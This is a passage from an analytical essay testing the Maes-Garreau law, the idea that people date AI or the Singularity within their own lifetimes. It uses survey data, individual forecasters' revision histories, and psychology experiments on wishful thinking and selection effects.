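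Experts also disagree when they answer the same question. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. If age shifts forecasts by a few years, the effect would be hard to find among disagreements this large.

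### A young group that expected a late Singularity

One survey, run in 2011 by an online community with a strong interest in AI, asked members for both their age and a date for the Singularity. The 1,090 respondents had a median age of 25, and half were between 21 and 30. Their median date was 2080, with a quarter of the answers at 2050 or earlier and a quarter at 2150 or later.

Apart from a few joke answers, the youngest respondent was fourteen and would be eighty-three in 2080. At least half of the people who gave a date therefore put the Singularity after their own eightieth birthday. On that assumption, the weak version fails even though the event ought to favor it and the group includes many enthusiasts.

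As with Kelly's chart, assuming a longer lifespan changes the result. A twenty-five-year-old in 2011 would be ninety-four in 2080, so the median date falls within a hundred-year life. Some respondents may have expected to live that long. On average, respondents gave about a 24 percent chance that someone already alive would live to a thousand.

The results fit the strong version poorly whatever lifespan we assume. The middle half of respondents' ages spanned nine years, but the middle half of their predicted dates spanned a century, so differences in age could explain very little of the disagreement. The individual answers are public, so anyone could calculate the correlation between age and waiting time, but that would be a weak test because so many respondents were in their twenties.

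### Does one person's date move?

We can also follow one person's forecasts over time. Under the strong version of the law, the predicted date should stay roughly fixed as the person ages. If she always says that AI is twenty years away, the date will move one year later each year. If she is responding to evidence, the date can move in either direction and by any amount.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists past forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. Their current forecasts are for top-expert-dominating AI, which they call TED-AI. The table compares their medians with Kurzweil's date for human-level AI and with the forecasts of 49 researchers who answered the same question in the 2016 survey and again for Zhang and colleagues.

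| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Later forecast if the date stayed fixed | Later forecast if the waiting time stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2029 (made in 2005) | 2029 (made in 2024) | 2029 | 2048 |
| Kokotajlo | about 2070 (2018) | December 2030 (January 2026) | 2070 | 2078 |
| Lifland | 2060 (2021) | January 2035 (January 2026) | 2060 | 2065 |
| 49 researchers | 2062 (2016) | 2076 (2019) | 2062 | 2065 |

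Only Kurzweil kept to a fixed date, and people can do that without thinking about death. For example, Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, and there is no reason to think he expected to die that year.

Kurzweil's case also shows how a forecast can move into a person's expected lifetime without changing. The date he predicted is one year beyond an eighty-year lifespan, but when he turned seventy-five in 2023, the average American his age could expect to live until about 2035.

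Kokotajlo's forecasts moved much more. The 2070 figure is a reconstruction, because the only forecast he recorded in 2018 was a 30 percent chance of AI matching human intelligence by 2040. His median was about 2050 in early 2020. By that November he gave a 50 percent chance of passing a "point of no return" by 2030, which is not quite the same event. His median later fell to 2027, then rose by more than three years in the year from January 2025.

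Kokotajlo's first forecast could have looked like support for the law if it had come from someone who was twenty-eight in 2018. She would turn eighty in 2070, so her death gap would have been zero. If she then made the same revisions as Kokotajlo, by January 2026 she would expect AI when she was about forty. Her death gap would be −40, although her expected year of death would hardly have changed.

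Lifland gives reasons for many of his revisions. In 2022 he moved his median from 2060 to 2050 after AI systems improved faster than he had expected on two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In July 2025 he moved it later by two years, partly because of corrections to his forecasting model. He also thinks that one earlier revision came partly from spending time around people who expected AI soon. In 2021 he had deliberately leaned towards later dates because he thought people interested in AI tend to be biased towards early ones.

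These histories are hard to reconcile with a strict form of the strong version, but we can't use them to estimate how common the bias is. Kokotajlo and Lifland are well known because of their forecasts, and people who never change their minds are less likely to publish a history of their revisions. Kokotajlo and Lifland also work together, so their forecasts are not independent. Kokotajlo attributes his move from 2027 to 2028 mainly to an argument that Lifland helped to develop. A person who responds to evidence might still shift each new estimate towards a convenient date, and we could detect this only by comparing people of different ages.

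The 49 researchers are a better sample in one respect, because nobody chose them for having made a famous prediction. Over a little more than three years, their combined date moved fourteen years later, but Zhang and colleagues found that this change was not statistically significant. The group is therefore too small to show whether the date stayed fixed or moved three years later.

### What about repeated surveys of different people?

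If each survey instead reaches new people with the same mix of ages, they will have as many years left to live as the previous respondents did. Under the strong version, they should give the same waiting time, so the predicted date should move later with each survey. A habit of saying "twenty years away" would have the same effect, so repeated surveys can't separate the two explanations, though a change in the waiting time would count against both.

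In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for machines that outperform humans at every task was 45 years in 2016, about 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The release of ChatGPT and other progress in AI between the last two surveys explain the change more plausibly than respondents' ages do. If a typical respondent in 2016 was in his early thirties, as the short careers suggest, he expected AI to arrive in his late seventies, so that result alone could easily look like a Maes-Garreau effect. By 2023 a person of the same age expected it in his mid-fifties. The later survey covered more conferences, but for the strong version to explain the change, its typical respondent would have to be about twenty years older.

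### What do short forecasts do to the test?

Many recent forecasts give much shorter timelines still. The blogger jessicata collects predictions about AI every year, and many of those from 2025 are about very large effects by 2030. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within three years. Nikola Jurkovic, a forecaster, gave a median date of the end of 2029 for AI better than humans at more than 95 percent of current intellectual work. The collection favors near-term predictions because they are quicker to check, so it doesn't show how common such views are.

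Short forecasts almost always satisfy the weak version of the law. The next table uses the 2024 life table to show the death gap at different ages for three waiting times. The first two waiting times are from the AI Impacts surveys, and the third is Kokotajlo's median as of January 2026.

| Age | Average years left | D if AI is 45 years away (2016 survey) | D if AI is 24 years away (2023 survey) | D if AI is 5 years away (Kokotajlo) |
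|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50.3 | −5.3 | −26.3 | −45.3 |
| 45 | 36.5 | +8.5 | −12.5 | −31.5 |
| 60 | 23.6 | +21.4 | +0.4 | −18.6 |
| 75 | 12.5 | +32.5 | +11.5 | −7.5 |
| 85 | 6.7 | +38.3 | +17.3 | −1.7 |

Only the thirty-year-old expects to see AI if the wait is 45 years, but even the eighty-five-year-old does if it is five. If everyone in a sample predicted AI in five years, nearly all of them would satisfy the weak version. Lifland's median of nine years gives nearly the same result, since anyone up to their late seventies can expect to live that long.

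The strong version, by contrast, becomes easier to reject. A thirty-year-old who expects AI in five years expects it forty-five years earlier than the strong version predicts. If all the waiting times in a sample are between one and ten years, the average wait can't fall by more than nine years between the ages of thirty and seventy-five. That is at most 0.2 years per year of age, whereas the strong version requires a fall of about 0.84, calculated from the life table. A slight partial bias could still exist, but it would be very hard to detect.

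A commenter on jessicata's collection wondered whether older people with a research background predicted later dates than the others. That would be the opposite of the strong version of the law, but the collection doesn't include ages, so we can't check.

Short forecasts also leave little room for the one-sided bias, since hardly anyone under eighty who thinks AI is five years away needs to move the date forward to expect to live to see it. A sixty-year-old who thinks AI is forty years away probably would need to, so her forecast could still show whether hope affects the date people give.

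## Why might people predict AI within their lifetimes, and does it matter if the technology would save them?

A sixty-year-old who predicts AI within twenty years may be hoping that it will save her life. Or she may find it hard to picture the world after her death, or want to sound relevant without risking embarrassment. It's also possible that her forecast is in the public record only because the people who talk about AI are those who expect it soon. The table shows what each explanation implies.

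| Explanation | Link between age and waiting time | If the forecaster dreads the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to escape death | Older people give shorter waits, most of all for life-saving technologies | No reason to shorten the wait |
| Limit of imagination | Older people give shorter waits | Same as for a welcome technology |
| Concern for reputation | None, unless people count the years to retirement | Same as for a welcome technology |
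| Selection | None, unless people speak only about what they expect to see | Early dates if fear leads people to speak out |

### How the explanations differ

If people predict AI within their lifetimes because they want to escape death, their predictions should depend more on how many years they have left than on their age. A thirty-year-old with a fatal illness has the same motive to expect a rescue soon as a healthy eighty-five-year-old.

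In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly says that change seems to be speeding up, so the next lifetime may be too unlike ours to imagine. He calls each person's death a "personal mini-singularity". This argument doesn't depend on hope, so it implies that people should also rarely date wars or disasters after their own deaths. But someone who can't picture 2090 might decline to give a date instead of moving the event to 2060. How far ahead people can imagine is also unclear. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* thought that most people have little mental picture of the world more than two decades after they die, which would leave a thirty-year-old about seventy years to choose from. Death can't be a strict limit, since about half of the people on Sotala's list put AI after their expected deaths.

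Concern for reputation could explain almost any date. Nick Bostrom called twenty years the "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, and Armstrong and Sotala did find many forecasts of 16 to 25 years. When the organizer of the reading group asked what date a purely self-interested person would choose, one participant suggested a date near enough to get a book deal and far enough away that people would forget the prediction. Another pointed out that economists rarely forecast more than five years ahead. Wrong forecasts seldom hurt economists, who can draw attention to their correct ones. People concerned for their reputations therefore seem to have reason to choose either five years or twenty. The organizer warned that it is tempting to find an incentive to explain whatever date people give.

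Concern for their reputations can also lead forecasters to choose later dates. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, observed that the field's past failures had made his colleagues careful to stay respectable. The safest date for a forecaster's reputation may be one after their death, which is the opposite of what the law predicts.

Selection usually makes public forecasts early at every age, but it could also produce the Maes-Garreau pattern among people whose forecasts are honest. Suppose equal numbers of thirty-year-olds and seventy-year-olds expect AI in 5, 20, 35 and 50 years, everyone expects to live to eighty, and only people who expect to see AI publish their forecasts. All the thirty-year-olds publish, and their average wait is 27.5 years. The only seventy-year-olds who publish are those who expect AI in 5 years. The average published wait therefore falls from 27.5 years to 5 with age,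 and every published date is within the forecaster's lifetime, even though nobody changed their forecast. Maes looked only at people who had publicly predicted uploading, so selection may have contributed to the match she found.

In its notes, the reading group roughly estimates how strong selection can be. The forecasts of researchers working on human-level AI look like the more optimistic half of other AI researchers' forecasts, and the group concludes that selection probably shifts the median by a few decades at most. Some of the difference may not be bias, since people who work on human-level AI may know more about how close it is.

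### Would human-level AI save anyone?

AI Impacts suggests that the law could hold for uploading and the Singularity even if it fails for human-level AI, because only the first two might directly save a person from death.

This argument depends on what forecasters think human-level AI would lead to. In Kelly's account, Maes's colleagues thought uploading would immediately follow superhuman AI. If they also expected human-level AI to become superhuman quickly, they had almost as much reason to want human-level AI early as to want uploading early.

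The AI researchers whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed expected a slower transition. According to the reading group's notes, they gave a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75 percent chance within thirty. A sixty-year-old today can expect to live about another 24 years. If human-level AI arrives in twenty, superintelligence would have to follow within about four years for her to see it, and by the researchers' estimates the chance of that is not much above 10 percent. She would have little reason to assume that living until human-level AI arrives would save her.

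So AI Impacts' distinction is reasonable for only some forecasters. If only a quarter of the people in a dataset see AI as a way to survive, even a strong pattern among them would look weak in the whole group. None of the published age tests separated forecasters by this belief.

If people expected a delay between human-level AI and the technology that would save them, their predicted dates for human-level AI would cluster earlier. Kurzweil puts human-level AI sixteen years before the merging of human minds with AI. Someone who shared that schedule and needed the merger to arrive just before death would date human-level AI about sixteen years before death. Armstrong and Sotala counted only dates within five years of death, so they would have missed this cluster. But Sotala's list of 37 people has only three dates between 11 and 20 years before death, so it shows no such cluster. A fixed delay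 shortens everyone's wait by the same amount, so a correlation between age and waiting time would still reveal the pattern. AI Impacts' near-zero correlation therefore counts against a widespread hope of this kind, even if people expect a delay.

### Do all life-saving technologies have the same deadline?

Uploading has to arrive before a person dies, but other ways of avoiding death have looser deadlines. Radical life extension could come in stages, with each treatment giving people more time to wait for the next. Kelly similarly says that a person's Maes-Garreau point moves later as lifespans grow. Cryonics, freezing a body after death in the hope of reviving it later, removes the deadline almost entirely, because a person who expects to be frozen can wait two centuries for revival.

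These differences would help show whether people's dates reflect hope of survival or an inability to imagine the world after they die. If hope drives the dates, predictions of cryonic revival shouldn't particularly tend to fall before the forecaster's death. If people can't imagine the world after they die, few of them should date revival long after their deaths, even though revival makes sense only after death. We would need the forecasters' birth years to make these comparisons. Maes's data on uploading are lost, and Armstrong, Sotala and AI Impacts studied human-level AI instead.

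The 2011 survey of an online community offers a little more evidence about the Singularity. Hope gave many respondents a reason to predict it a decade or two earlier, but the typical date was still beyond an ordinary lifespan.

### Does wanting something make people expect it?

Psychologists have studied whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it more, mostly with card games and sports. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed experiments on this effect, called the desirability bias. It excluded studies that found only a correlation between what people want and what they expect. For example, in the 1932 US presidential election, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters and 73 percent of Hoover's expected their own candidate to win. This doesn't prove wishful thinking, because what voters know about a candidate can affect both their preference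 and their forecast, and some voters may prefer whoever they expect to win. To isolate the effect of wanting an outcome, researchers need to control which outcome each participant wants.

In the most common experiment, people draw from a pack containing a known share of marked cards. Drawing a marked card wins them something in one condition and loses them something in the other. Before each draw, they say whether they expect a marked card. When Marks tried this with children in 1951, with one picture card in ten, nearly half expected to draw the picture if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Adults show a smaller effect. In a 1953 version with students, 61 percent expected a winning card and 48 percent a losing one, averaged over packs with different shares of marked cards.

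Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of the experiments for which they could calculate an effect:

| Question | Samples | People | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcome will happen? (games of chance) | 12 | 841 | 2.26 times the odds of predicting it |
| How likely is the outcome? (games of chance) | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations higher |
| How likely is the outcome? (contests and similar events) | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations higher |

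Multiplying the odds by 2.26 means that if 40 percent of people predict a card they don't want, about 60 percent would predict it if they wanted it. But wanting a card had essentially no effect on how likely people judged it to be. The effect for contests is small by the usual standards, and individual results varied widely, with one in the opposite direction.

The difference between predictions and judgments of likelihood could have been specific to the card task, since people who know that half the pack is marked can answer "50 percent." Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, looked for the same difference using a basketball game, where nobody knew the odds. They showed 269 students a video of a close game between a red team and a white team. A coin flip assigned each student a team, and the student would get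 a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but was one point behind.

Park and colleagues asked some students which team would win and others which team was *more likely* to win. Logically, the two questions should get the same answer, but 75 percent of the first group named their own team, compared with 49 percent of the second. Nearly all the difference came from students who had the white team, which most people thought was in the weaker position. Among these students, 74 percent of those asked which team would win chose white, compared with 31 percent of those asked which was more likely to win. In a later experiment with an endurance race, the difference again came from people who had been given the competitor who was behind.

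This resembles the one-sided form of the Maes-Garreau law, in which hope affects only the predictions of people who would otherwise expect to die before AI arrives. If the experiments are a guide, wishful thinking should affect public announcements more than surveys, because someone who announces that AI will arrive in 2045 is making a prediction, while surveys often ask when AI will have a 50 percent chance of existing. This might explain part of the gap between public statements and surveys. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, propose that people are often realistic about likelihoods but become optimistic when they feel they are guessing, and a date for AI is largely a guess.

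### How well do the experiments carry over to AI?

Wishful thinking could be stronger in forecasts of AI than in a laboratory for several reasons. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their hopes when they know their answers can be checked, partly to avoid being wrong and partly to avoid disappointment. The students watching basketball learned the result within minutes, but a forecaster who names a year decades away won't be checked for a long time and may die before then.

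In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which 1,714 people had to identify visual patterns. People were less likely to correctly identify patterns that meant a possible electric shock or loss of money. The effect was stronger when the patterns were harder to tell apart, and it disappeared when money could only be gained. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that negative emotions are an important cause of wishful thinking. If so, fear of death may be more likely to bias forecasts than the prospect of new inventions or wealth. But people in these experiments were judging a pattern in front of them, not estimating a date several decades away.

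*Predicting World Cup results* describes an experiment in which researchers promised people money if a randomly chosen soccer team won. People then rated that team's chances higher, but the researchers got a similar result when they only drew attention to a team. Someone who thinks about AI all day might likewise expect it sooner without hoping for it. *Not by desire alone*, however, argues that later experiments have eased doubts about whether the desirability bias exists, and it traces part of the bias to people's wish to keep their beliefs consistent with one another.

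Krizan and Windschitl considered only outcomes that people could not control, because someone who wants an outcome may work to bring it about. An AI researcher who badly wants AI by 2045 and plans to spend her career building it can reasonably expect it a little sooner, although one person's work would rarely change the date by much.

### Do people who welcome AI expect it sooner?

AI Impacts proposed testing whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which covered both subjects, 68 percent thought good outcomes from machines that outperform people at every task were more likely than bad ones. Finding out whether these optimists also gave earlier dates would require comparing each person's two answers.

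Even if the optimists did give earlier dates, hope might not be the reason. As with Roosevelt's supporters, something else could cause both beliefs. A researcher whose experiments keep succeeding may come to think that AI is close and that people will be able to control it. Wishful thinking could also exist without producing a correlation between optimism and early dates. Some people fear AI because they think it is close, which leaves little time to make it safe. Their early dates could hide the effect of hope on the optimists' dates.

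Who answers a survey can also affect its results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers thought the 2023 results leaned towards alarm. Suppose that a hundred researchers divide evenly into those who welcome AI and those who fear it, and that half of each group expect it soon. The 25 who welcome AI but don't expect it soon don't reply because the survey doesn't interest them. Among the 75 who do reply, everyone who welcomes AI expects it soon, compared with half of those who fear it. This would look like strong wishful thinking, even though hope had no effect on anyone's forecast.

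A survey about the Maes-Garreau law would also need to ask people whether they expect AI to save their own lives. Someone can think that AI will be good for society without expecting this, and then her own mortality gives her no reason to want AI early.

### Forecasters who expect AI soon and fear it

The wish to survive can't easily explain why some people expect AI soon and also expect it to be disastrous. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Someone who agrees with Yampolskiy has no selfish reason to hope for AI within her lifetime, so wishful thinking would lead her to predict it later than the evidence suggests.

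The other explanations fit her better. A person who thinks a catastrophe is ten years away has much more reason to speak publicly than one who thinks it is a century away, so selection would produce many early warnings among public predictions. She may also lean towards early dates on purpose. Park and colleagues mention research suggesting that people can become more pessimistic when too much optimism would do more harm than too much pessimism. If AI is dangerous, preparing ten years too late could be far worse than ten years too early.

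Many people have more mixed views. In the 2023 survey, 48 percent of the researchers who were optimistic overall gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, while 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely good one. Age could affect how people feel about such a gamble. If AI were equally likely to kill everyone or to end aging, a thirty-year-old would be risking about fifty years of life and an eighty-five-year-old fewer than seven, so the older person might want AI soon despite fearing it.

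Armstrong and Sotala did not separate hopeful predictors from fearful ones. If many of the forecasts they studied came from people who feared AI, a moderate age pattern among hopeful predictors would have been harder to see.

### How large a bias could the age tests have missed?

The experiments give a rough idea of how much hope might shift a forecast. If the older half of a group wants AI to arrive in time to save them, and the younger half expects to see it anyway, we can treat the experimental effects as differences between the two halves' waiting times. An odds ratio of 2.26 corresponds to about 0.45 standard deviations. For each size of bias, the table also shows how much more likely AI Impacts' correlation of −0.017 would be without the bias than with it.

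| Effect in experiments | Shift if waiting times have a standard deviation of 40 years | Expected correlation | Evidence for no bias, 40 ages | Evidence for no bias, 65 ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged likelihood of contests and similar events (0.20) | 8 years | −0.10 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Predictions in games of chance (0.45) | 18 years | −0.22 | 2.2 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |

Neither comparison provides strong evidence, though an 18-year shift would matter a lot to anyone relying on the forecasts. The true effect could be smaller than in the experiments, because many of those experiments compared an outcome people wanted with one they wanted to avoid, while the younger forecasters here just have less at stake. It could also be larger, because people care more about survival than about a candy bar.

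The missing age pattern is therefore evidence against the idea that a wish to escape death largely determines the dates people give. But it is only weak evidence against a bias of the size found in experiments, and weaker still against the influence of hopes unrelated to the forecaster's own death. For example, a parent who hopes AI will cure a child's illness may want it just as urgently at thirty as at sixty.
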